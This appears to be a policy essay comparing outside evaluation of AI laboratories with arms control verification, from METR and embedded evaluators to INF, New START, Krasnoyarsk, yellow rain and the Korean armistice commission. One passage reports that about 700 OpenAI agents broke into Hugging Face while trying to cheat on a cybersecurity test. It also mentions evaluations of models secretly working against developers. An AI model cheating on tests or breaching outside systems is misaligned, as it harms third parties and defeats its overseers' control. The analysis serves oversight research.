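According to VentureBeat, both companies found that models built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules. General chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Anthropic therefore rated some of its competitor's models well and others poorly, which is more believable than uniform praise or blame would have been.

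Each company wrote up its own findings, and the two published at the same time. This made it harder for either to answer a harsh report with a harsher one, though both could still have been gentle in the hope of getting the same treatment. The exercise also avoided most of the tradeoff between transparency and security because anyone could already use the models, but this makes it less informative about verification. OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the reports came out, and a government worried about a secret training run would want to know about models that nobody outside the laboratory had seen.

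### What outside evaluators get to see

Developers also show unreleased models to outside organisations such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers). In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. METR (2026) disclosed these conditions at the top of the page, so readers could allow for OpenAI's influence, but they could not see what, if anything, the approval process had removed.

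Other projects gave METR more freedom. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models. According to METR (2026), each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR also stated that, apart from any omissions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A treaty inspector could make the same kind of statement about a redacted log without revealing the redacted content.

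METR has also criticised companies it relies on. In May 2026, it concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey Anthropic cited was weak evidence (METR, 2026). An evaluator that wants to be invited back has little reason to invent such a criticism, so this one deserves attention. Readers cannot tell from published criticisms how often evaluators soften criticisms or leave them out.

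The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, but it needs their consent to examine unreleased models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, OpenAI said it had worked with the British and American government institutes, METR and other outside organisations, and had given outside assessors early versions of o3 and the final release candidates. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, so OpenAI chooses which findings appear there.

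Some evaluators also take money or computing time from the developer. Stan Ventures, summarising a policy that OpenAI published in November 2025, says the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. Gujarat's central pool also paid auditors regardless of their findings, but a plant there could not choose a different auditor the following year.

Lack of time can limit an investigation as much as lack of access. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. In August they reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that the three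 investigators initially had two days on site and eventually got six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Inspectors checking a large data centre's logs would have the same difficulty, and both governments would have to trust the software that read the logs for them.

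### Who sets the test conditions

A result can also depend on conditions that the inspected party helped to choose. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive environments that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks and passes the model's answers back. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI said Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models.

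Both scores are genuine. The standard setup is fairer for comparing developers, but the developer's setup may come closer to what the model can do in practice, which matters more to someone worried about danger. If an agreement required extra checks for any model that scored over 80%, the developer would argue for using the standard setup, and its rival would argue for using the developer's. The two governments would have to agree on a setup before either knew which models would be affected.

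Scoring rules can have a similar effect even when the evaluator controls them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that its measure of how long a software task the model could handle depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The signatories pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had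 settled who would fund these evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

The companies soon began negotiating over publication. OpenAI's principles for assessors included time for it to fix problems before anyone published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, from unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

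Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved in. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes terms much closer to the original pledge. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms of four of these arrangements are below.

| Arrangement | Subject | Main limits on access | Publication |
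|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | No customer data or protected legal exchanges, and model architecture only when Anthropic clears it | No company veto; Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects which staff Apollo can talk to and may withhold some information | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential material |
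| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Public findings, but none about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | "Deep access", with few details | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

METR will also work at OpenAI, examining the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than what METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the four projects but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that no evaluator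 could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Employees may be wary of talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, their former colleagues may decide it is safer to say nothing.

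Apollo's agreement deals with part of this problem. Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the restrictions on Apollo "meta-transparency". Readers can then draw the same sort of inference from OpenAI's refusal as they would from a laboratory's refusal to show its chip records.

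Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. This gives the most freedom to evaluators whose habits the company already knows, though a company can defend it as caution with unfamiliar evaluators.

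Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but the two companies already run a joint business group, and Accenture might not want to embarrass a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down.

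These arrangements mostly lack the changes made in Gujarat. The companies choose their evaluators and agree on the scope with each one, and no second team repeats a random share of the work. Transluce comes closest to doing so, because it will examine tests that OpenAI has already run on its own models, but OpenAI chose both the tests and Transluce.

### From firms to rival states

American AI companies accept evaluators voluntarily, but their government could force them to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its four evaluators, citing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. Courts also protect the companies, since Anthropic could sue an evaluator who passed its secrets to a competitor. The US government could not expect a Chinese court to punish a Chinese inspector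 for doing the same, so it would probably offer much less access.

The evidence from Gujarat is about verifiers who are too lenient because they want to keep a client, so it applies most directly to auditors whom a laboratory hires in its own country, or to a third country that rents data centres to the party it inspects. Having someone else repeat the checks would also expose violations invented by an inspector from a hostile rival, but nobody has tested whether Gujarat's other changes would make that inspector more accurate.

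Companies that share a government already fear losing secrets to each other. Clubic reports that Anthropic restricts METR's access to model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Reuters, the companies discussed measures that included having employees watch evaluators as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Governments could also have staff watch inspectors, but they could not keep a Chinese inspector from working for China. Rival governments would need either equipment that keeps the secrets from the inspector or an international inspectorate whose staff both sides trusted.

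Some of METR's terms at Anthropic could work between states that share no court. The parties could agree beforehand on narrow categories that an inspected laboratory may black out, such as customer names, and leave inspectors free to say publicly when the redactions go too far. If Chinese inspectors announced that redactions had kept them from confirming the size of an American training run, the United States would have to show more or remain under suspicion, but the announcement would not reveal its secrets.

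## Rival states that inspected each other

Washington and Moscow had no common court either, but by the summer of 1988 their officers were measuring each other's missiles. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START (1991) and New START (2010) limited the longer-range weapons the two countries aimed at each other. Under all three treaties, each government sent its own inspectors to the other's sites.

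### How the inspections worked

For the INF inspections, each government first listed where its missiles were, how many it had, and their weights and dimensions, and the other side's inspectors then checked the list. Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the American inspectors, had 60 days to cover 133 Soviet facilities. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk from the treaty's first year, he stressed that he could visit only the listed sites and examine only the systems the treaty covered.

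Within those limits, the inspectors saw a great deal. At a secret test range east of Volgograd, some of Lajoie's inspectors stepped inside a missile canister to get out of the rain. The Soviets at first said the SS-20, the missile that most worried Washington, was too unstable to leave its canister. They later took one out, separated its two stages and let the Americans weigh and measure both with American equipment.

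The inspectors then watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. They could also return to listed sites at short notice. According to a Soviet account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a team named the site only after it had entered the country. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and it could stay for 24 hours. According to the Federation's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, each side could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. The teams carried a neutron detector to tell one missile from another through its canister, but otherwise little more than tape measures, scales, torches and cameras.

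Each side also kept about 30 people permanently at one of the other's factories. The Americans lived at Votkinsk in the Urals, where the Soviets had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. The SS-25 was permitted, but its second stage was within six inches of the same size. The Americans measured every missile that left and planned to X-ray it, to rule out an SS-20 hidden inside an SS-25. The Soviets watched a private company's plant in Utah, where a double fence separated the buildings that had made banned rocket motors from the rest of the site.

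If something did not match the declaration, an inspector could ask the escorts to explain. If he was not satisfied, he could have the object photographed with his team's Polaroid camera, but an escort had to take the two pictures, one for each government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* explains that officials in the capitals then decided whether to raise the "ambiguity" in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. This left the judgement to governments that had a stake in it, but both had the same photographic evidence.

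Reciprocity restrained both sides. Lajoie's agency sent inspectors abroad and also escorted the Soviet inspectors who came to American bases, so if it made an unreasonable demand in the Urals, the Soviets might make the same demand in Utah. The agency also had to bring in the allies, because the treaty placed legal duties only on the two superpowers but inspections in third countries needed those countries' consent, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, a history of how the treaty worked in Europe. Lajoie found that the Dutch, Belgians, Germans, British and Italians each had a slightly different idea of what a "full escort" meant.

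### From START to New START

A limit on weapons is harder to verify than a ban, because finding a missile doesn't by itself prove a violation. START therefore had more kinds of inspection than the INF Treaty, which had five. Miasnikov (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Bilateral Arms Control Regime*, counts fourteen, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts nine and treats exhibitions of equipment separately. Miasnikov reports that by 2003 Russian experts thought the system excessive.

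START estimated each side's warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile and multiplying it by the number of missiles. The result was easy to verify but could be far from the truth. In July 2009, the treaty's rules attributed more than 5,900 deployed warheads to the United States, while the Pentagon put the figure below 2,200. New START used actual counts instead. Each side declared how many warheads every missile carried, and inspectors could choose a missile and check. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, the inspected side could cover each warhead so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

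Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Up to ten of them could be at sites with deployed weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Suppose inspectors count the warheads on one randomly chosen missile during each of those ten inspections. If 5% of missiles carry an undeclared warhead, the inspectors have a 40% chance of finding at least one in a year. If 20% do, the chance is 89%. Inspectors with a small quota are therefore likely to catch a violation large enough to matter militarily, though they will often miss a minor one.

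Both sides used all 18 inspections in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications about the movement and status of weapons, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. At the start of the second year, the magazine quoted Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, as saying that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one a day or so later. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026). Each side could compare this running record with its satellite pictures and inspection reports, so a false entry had to agree with all the others to go unnoticed.

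These inspections still had limits. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes an on-site inspection as a snapshot of one place at one time, and notes that no agreement allows "fishing expeditions". Inspectors checked declared sites, and states relied on satellites to search the rest of the country.

### How each arrangement ended

INF inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, because both sides had long since destroyed their missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new cruise missile in breach of the treaty. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a report from a think tank sceptical of arms control, points out that the inspections had ended many years earlier and concludes that a party should not relax verification when relations improve.

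More inspections might not have settled that dispute. Washington said the missile could fly farther than 500 kilometres, which Moscow denied. An inspector could have measured the missile's length and the size of its fuel tank, but each government would probably have kept its opinion. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August.

START expired in December 2009 after its full fifteen-year term, and no inspections took place until New START came into force 14 months later. New START inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). On 31 January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. Three weeks later, as relations worsened over the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation,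 and data exchanges ended. Both sides said they were still observing the treaty's limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump called the treaty a bad deal that Russia was "grossly" violating and asked for a new one. His under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, argued that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense, since it ignored China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). Russia's foreign minister said later that month that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, but each side can now check the other only through its own intelligence. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, said in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*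 that the real loss would be transparency.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

None of these systems collapsed because inspectors made a false accusation. New START's inspections stopped because of a pandemic and then a war. Once the host stopped admitting the rival's inspectors, they could do nothing, and a treaty body would have had the same problem.

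### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States has accused Moscow of many violations, and two accusations from the 1980s show how differently the claims of an accuser with its own stakes can turn out. One concerned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. Such a defence would need large radars, which take years to build, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward.

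In July 1983 American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. One of its buildings would stand 270 feet tall, yet American analysts had apparently missed the radar for a year or more, perhaps because they had no reason to search that region. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

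The Reagan administration had an interest in finding a violation because it was promoting its own missile defence programme, which the ABM Treaty restricted. It sent officials to brief allies on that programme and on Soviet violations together. In January 1984 it said the radar was "almost certainly" a violation. A year later it dropped the qualification and added that Soviet activities suggested preparations for a nationwide defence.

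The joint commission for the ABM Treaty made no progress. Soviet delegates argued there that nobody could judge a radar before it was switched on. In 1987 the Soviets let a group of US congressmen visit the site. The visitors thought the radar was poorly suited both to space tracking, which was the Soviet explanation, and to directing a missile defence, which was the most alarming American one. They took it to be an early-warning radar that was not far enough along to count as a violation. Koch and colleagues say that reading contradicts the treaty's negotiating record.

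In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to its dismantling without conditions, and a month later his foreign minister called the radar a "clear violation". Former Soviet officials have since said that building at a legal site in the far north would have been very expensive because of the permafrost, and that they expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. Koch and colleagues think nobody is likely to learn the full reason for the breach.

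The United States was right that the radar violated the treaty, but it never proved its most serious claim about the motive, that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide defence. Allied governments agreed that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the argument about a nationwide defence. The dispute was settled partly because the treaty's rule concerned the radar's location and direction, which anyone with a satellite picture and a map could check, and partly because the Soviet Union acquired a leader who wanted better relations more than he wanted the radar.

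The dispute also did less damage than many in Washington had predicted. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the superpowers signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that made people ill, and a laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons produced by moulds, on a leaf from Cambodia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poison to its allies, which would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

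Later investigations undermined the evidence piece by piece. Scientists found that the yellow spots were full of pollen whose protein had been digested. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, proposed that the spots were bee droppings. In 1984 he and the bee researcher Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where wild honeybees fly out in swarms to defecate, and were caught in a shower of yellow spots. Government chemists in the United States and Britain tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins. An American team that re-interviewed refugees found that earlier interviewers had asked leading questions and often failed to separate what people had seen from what they had heard.

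In *Yellow Rain: The Story Collapses* (1987), Meselson, Julian Robinson and Jeanne Guillemin pieced together much of this from declassified documents. The US government has never withdrawn the charge, and a few researchers still defend parts of it, but most specialists reject it.

The radar stayed in place throughout the dispute, whereas the yellow rain samples were small, came from a war zone through many hands and could not be collected again. The US government also announced its conclusion before anyone had tested enough ordinary leaves from the same forests. If the laboratories had tested clean leaves mixed with the suspicious ones, without knowing which were which, they might have found the mistake within months.

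In the same years, the United States made an accusation that proved correct. It said that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from a secret weapons laboratory. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found that explanation plausible. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson's investigation in the city then confirmed it. Nobody could have worked out which of these charges was true just by knowing who had an interest in making them.

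Under the declared-run agreement, an undeclared data centre would be like the radar, since other governments could photograph it themselves. An accusation, based on leaked logs and an informant, that a laboratory had secretly trained a model last spring would be more like the yellow rain allegations.

### Three inspections or seven

In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number followed from the science. If seismographs picked up 50 tremors a year that could be earthquakes or explosions, and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If better seismographs cut the doubtful tremors to ten, the chances would be 30% and 70%. The value of an inspection depended on the instruments, which were improving, and Washington had already lowered its demand from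 about twenty a year.

Both leaders also had to satisfy people at home. President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, and his military chiefs disliked a full ban. Nikita Khrushchev believed that American officials had hinted that three inspections would be enough, and he had persuaded his colleagues on that basis. A demand for seven looked to him like bad faith. He also wanted to fix the number before discussing what the inspectors could do, while the Americans wanted to settle what an inspection would involve first. One Soviet ambassador complained that the Americans wanted to argue about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces this disagreement about what to settle first back to 1946.

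Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban negotiations, also called *The Politics of Verification* (1999), treats such disputes as bargaining within countries as well as between them. Almost everyone in Washington could support "adequate" verification because the word committed them to nothing, but the coalition broke up when somebody had to choose a number. Supporters of a ban meant enough verification to catch a programme of tests that could change the military balance, while opponents could mean enough to catch every test, which no system could guarantee.

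Later officials defined the term more carefully. Under President Nixon, officials considered verification adequate if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Reagan's officials preferred "effective" verification and generally asked for more. Even under the more careful definition, politicians still have to decide what is significant.

An opponent of an agreement can demand more inspection without admitting to opposing it. In the SALT talks of the early 1970s, Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. In the negotiating record that SIPRI examined, 20 of 22 American verification proposals involved intrusive monitoring, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones, but it is hard to tell how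 many either government wanted the other to accept. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, was asked whether America would really let communists walk around its defence plants. He doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like to see Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

When the Soviets accepted inspectors in 1987, some critics changed their argument. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* said that Washington had failed to respond effectively to Soviet violations since 1961, so inspections would achieve little unless the treaty contained penalties. This objection was fair, and the US response to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk partly supports it, because Koch and colleagues found that the United States adopted no measure aimed specifically at the radar. But it concerned enforcement, which more inspectors could not have fixed.

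### Argentina, Brazil and a second inspector

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were both military dictatorships and kept their nuclear programmes largely outside international inspection. Elected governments replaced the generals in the 1980s, and the two presidents began showing each other their sensitive nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials.

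Argentina and Brazil send inspectors to each other's nuclear plants through ABACC, a treaty body. Most of the inspectors work for the two countries' nuclear authorities, and ABACC calls on them as needed. They count and weigh nuclear material, check seals and compare the results with the operator's records. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, so neither can outvote the other.

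The obvious weakness of mutual inspection is that two neighbours that both value their nuclear industries might collude, so a clearance from either is weak evidence. The IAEA therefore inspects the same plants under a further agreement, which came into force in 1994. The IAEA and the neighbours' joint agency share equipment and often visit together, but each has to reach its own conclusion. Outsiders who distrust Argentina and Brazil can rely on the IAEA, while each neighbour also has its own inspectors at the other's plants.

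The IAEA's presence did not remove the fear of espionage. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect the design, and the IAEA wanted to see more. Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the machines, but not the machines themselves. That access was enough to follow the uranium through the plant.

For the declared-run agreement, this would mean American inspectors in China, Chinese inspectors in the United States and an international team that could repeat their work. ABACC had an easier start, though, because neither Argentina nor Brazil had nuclear weapons, each had only a few important sites, and both governments already wanted to end their rivalry when they created the agency.

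### Measuring together before agreeing

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had still not approved it in 1988. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were.

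The two governments agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a device in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan in September. Teams from both countries measured each explosion with seismographs and with a cable run down a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. With two explosions of known size, each side could correct the readings it took from a distance. The results supported the seismologists who thought that Washington had been overestimating the size of Soviet tests. Negotiators finished new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

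The experiment helped because the two sides disagreed about an instrument, and they could read it together at the same hole without having to trust each other. Egel and Vaynman use such joint experiments as evidence that a government can change its view of how much information it needs.

The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work among many countries, and Daley recommends its long preparation for the full test ban as a model for AI. The group began in 1976, when no ban was in sight, and ran worldwide trials of seismic data exchange in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Each trial revealed practical faults, such as slow communications and incompatible records, that the scientists could fix without settling any political question. An American and a Chinese laboratory could run a similar trial by each training a model of an agreed size while both countries measured the power use, heat and network traffic.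 The laboratories would not have to use secret algorithms, and the countries would learn how far off their estimates were.

### Why hostile states let inspectors in

States have made only about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which examines why adversaries sometimes accept intrusive inspection and at other times settle for self-reporting. Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval helps explain the difference, because a change of leader or a political crisis makes other governments less sure of their earlier judgments about the country.

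How governments respond depends on what they previously expected of each other. Those that had been getting along without a formal agreement may hedge by signing one with light monitoring. Governments that expected to be cheated may decide that cooperation is now worth the risk, but only with strong inspections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 1 to a government if its rival is sincere, −2 if the rival cheats, and 0 if inspectors catch the cheating in time. Inspections reduce the deal's value by 0.3. If the government thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is sincere, the deal is worth −0.2 with inspections and −1.7 without them, so it signs neither version. If an upheaval raises that chance to 40%, the values become 0.1 and −0.8, and the government has a reason to sign the inspected deal even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

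The INF Treaty fits this account. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him to discuss how much verification to demand, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity after the Iran-Contra scandal. Vaynman thinks these doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible. Their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in those years, including Gorbachev's wish to spend less on weapons and the Soviet leadership's new view of how much it needed to hide.

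If this argument is right, lasting hostility between Washington and Beijing would be a poor setting for AI inspections, and an unexpected change in either capital might provide a better one. Negotiators would need to have a tested system ready by then, because another such change could end the opportunity.

### What the missile treaties had that AI lacks

Lajoie considered most of his inspectors' work uncomplicated because missiles were large and had "a very obvious physical signature". He had a list of 133 places to go and used a tape measure to check whether he had found an SS-20. A data centre is also large, and its chips can be counted, but the declared-run agreement concerns what the chips do, which nobody can tell by looking at them. After a run, an operator can also copy the model file in minutes, whereas missiles could not be copied and inspectors could watch them being sawn in half.

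Washington and Moscow were also roughly equal. Each had thousands of warheads and similar things to hide, so the same rules were about as hard on both. Egel and Vaynman doubt that parity is essential, and the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy a thousand more missiles than the United States. But China has refused to join nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller, and a foreign ministry spokesman called the idea "neither fair nor reasonable" in February 2026. If China thinks it is behind in computing power, it may say the same about opening its data centres. The United States may see no reason to show its methods to a country trying to catch up.

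The superpowers also had practice before the INF Treaty, having watched each other by satellite for a quarter of a century and argued about the results in a joint commission for fifteen years. China and the United States, by contrast, last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue after American arms transfers to Taiwan.

Private ownership may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The Soviet inspectors in Utah worked at a company's plant, and the fence around part of it let the company continue other work next door. An AI laboratory could similarly keep its largest runs in one building with its own entrance and power supply. Keeping the rules up to date would be harder. An SS-20 was the same size in 1991 as in 1987, but an AI agreement that lasted as long as New START would have to account for many generations of chips developed after the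 parties signed it.

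## Third parties with interests of their own

Washington and Moscow had the equipment to inspect each other and enough at stake to pay for it. Enemies that have fewer means or will not admit each other's officers often bring in a third party, which usually has interests of its own. The same questions apply to every monitor: what it wanted, what it could see, who could block it, whether both sides believed it, and what happened. The cases below were chosen for variety, so they can show how a monitor succeeds or fails, but not how often.

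| Monitor | What it wanted | Access | Who could block it | Did both sides believe it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea commission, 1953–56 | Two members backed the North, and the UN side chose the other two | Ten ports of entry, with notice | Any two of its four members | No | Inspections ended, but the armistice held |
| Indochina commission, from 1954 | One Western, one communist and one non-aligned member | Whatever the local governments allowed | The governments it inspected | Seldom | A wider war |
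| US mission in Sinai, 1976–82 | A lasting settlement and influence with both sides | Sensors and staff at two passes | Neither side alone | Largely | A peace treaty |
| US-led committee in Lebanon, from 2024 | Hezbollah disarmed and a quiet border | Mostly through the two armies | The governments it relied on | No | War again in March 2026 |
| US-led centre for Gaza, from 2025 | Hamas disarmed and the ceasefire kept | Drones and reports from others | Israel, which controlled entry | No | A ceasefire with repeated killing |
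| UN inspectors in Iraq, 1991–98 | Iraq disarmed, though some staff also served their own governments | Very wide, when Iraq allowed it | Iraq | No | Inspections collapsed |
| UN inspectors in Iraq, 2002–03 | To establish what weapons remained | Very wide | Iraq, at the risk of war | Washington did not | Invasion |
| IAEA in Iran | To keep its access | Narrower after June 2025 | Iran | No | Uranium stocks unchecked |

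### Korea: two votes against two

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 barred both sides from building up their forces. They could replace worn-out weapons piece for piece, but only through five named ports of entry on each side. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a nation's combat forces had not fought in the war (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*).

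In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. At Manpo railway station they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the declarations exactly. In November 1953 about thirty people, including interpreters and liaison officers, inspected a station at Sinuiju and found many boxes of apples. The head of the Swedish delegation thought real control would take at least a hundred inspection sites.

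The voting rule made this worse. According to a British government answer in Parliament, recorded in Hansard, a two-two vote could stop the commission from sending a team. If a team did go, the Polish and Czechoslovak members could still prevent an agreed report.

In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection at Uiju airfield because it believed North Korea had brought in fighter aircraft in crates since the armistice. The commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. The team eventually saw combat aircraft but no crates, and the Swiss member asked for the flight records, which would have shown when the aircraft arrived. The North Koreans did not produce them. The Polish and Czechoslovak members proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war, but Sweden and Switzerland refused to sign, and the commission reported nothing.

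The Korean commission's members had to agree before they could report anything, unlike Krishna and Morgan's opposed experts, who advise separately. Separate reports from the same visit could have provided most of the information needed by establishing that all four members had seen combat aircraft and that the base had withheld its records.

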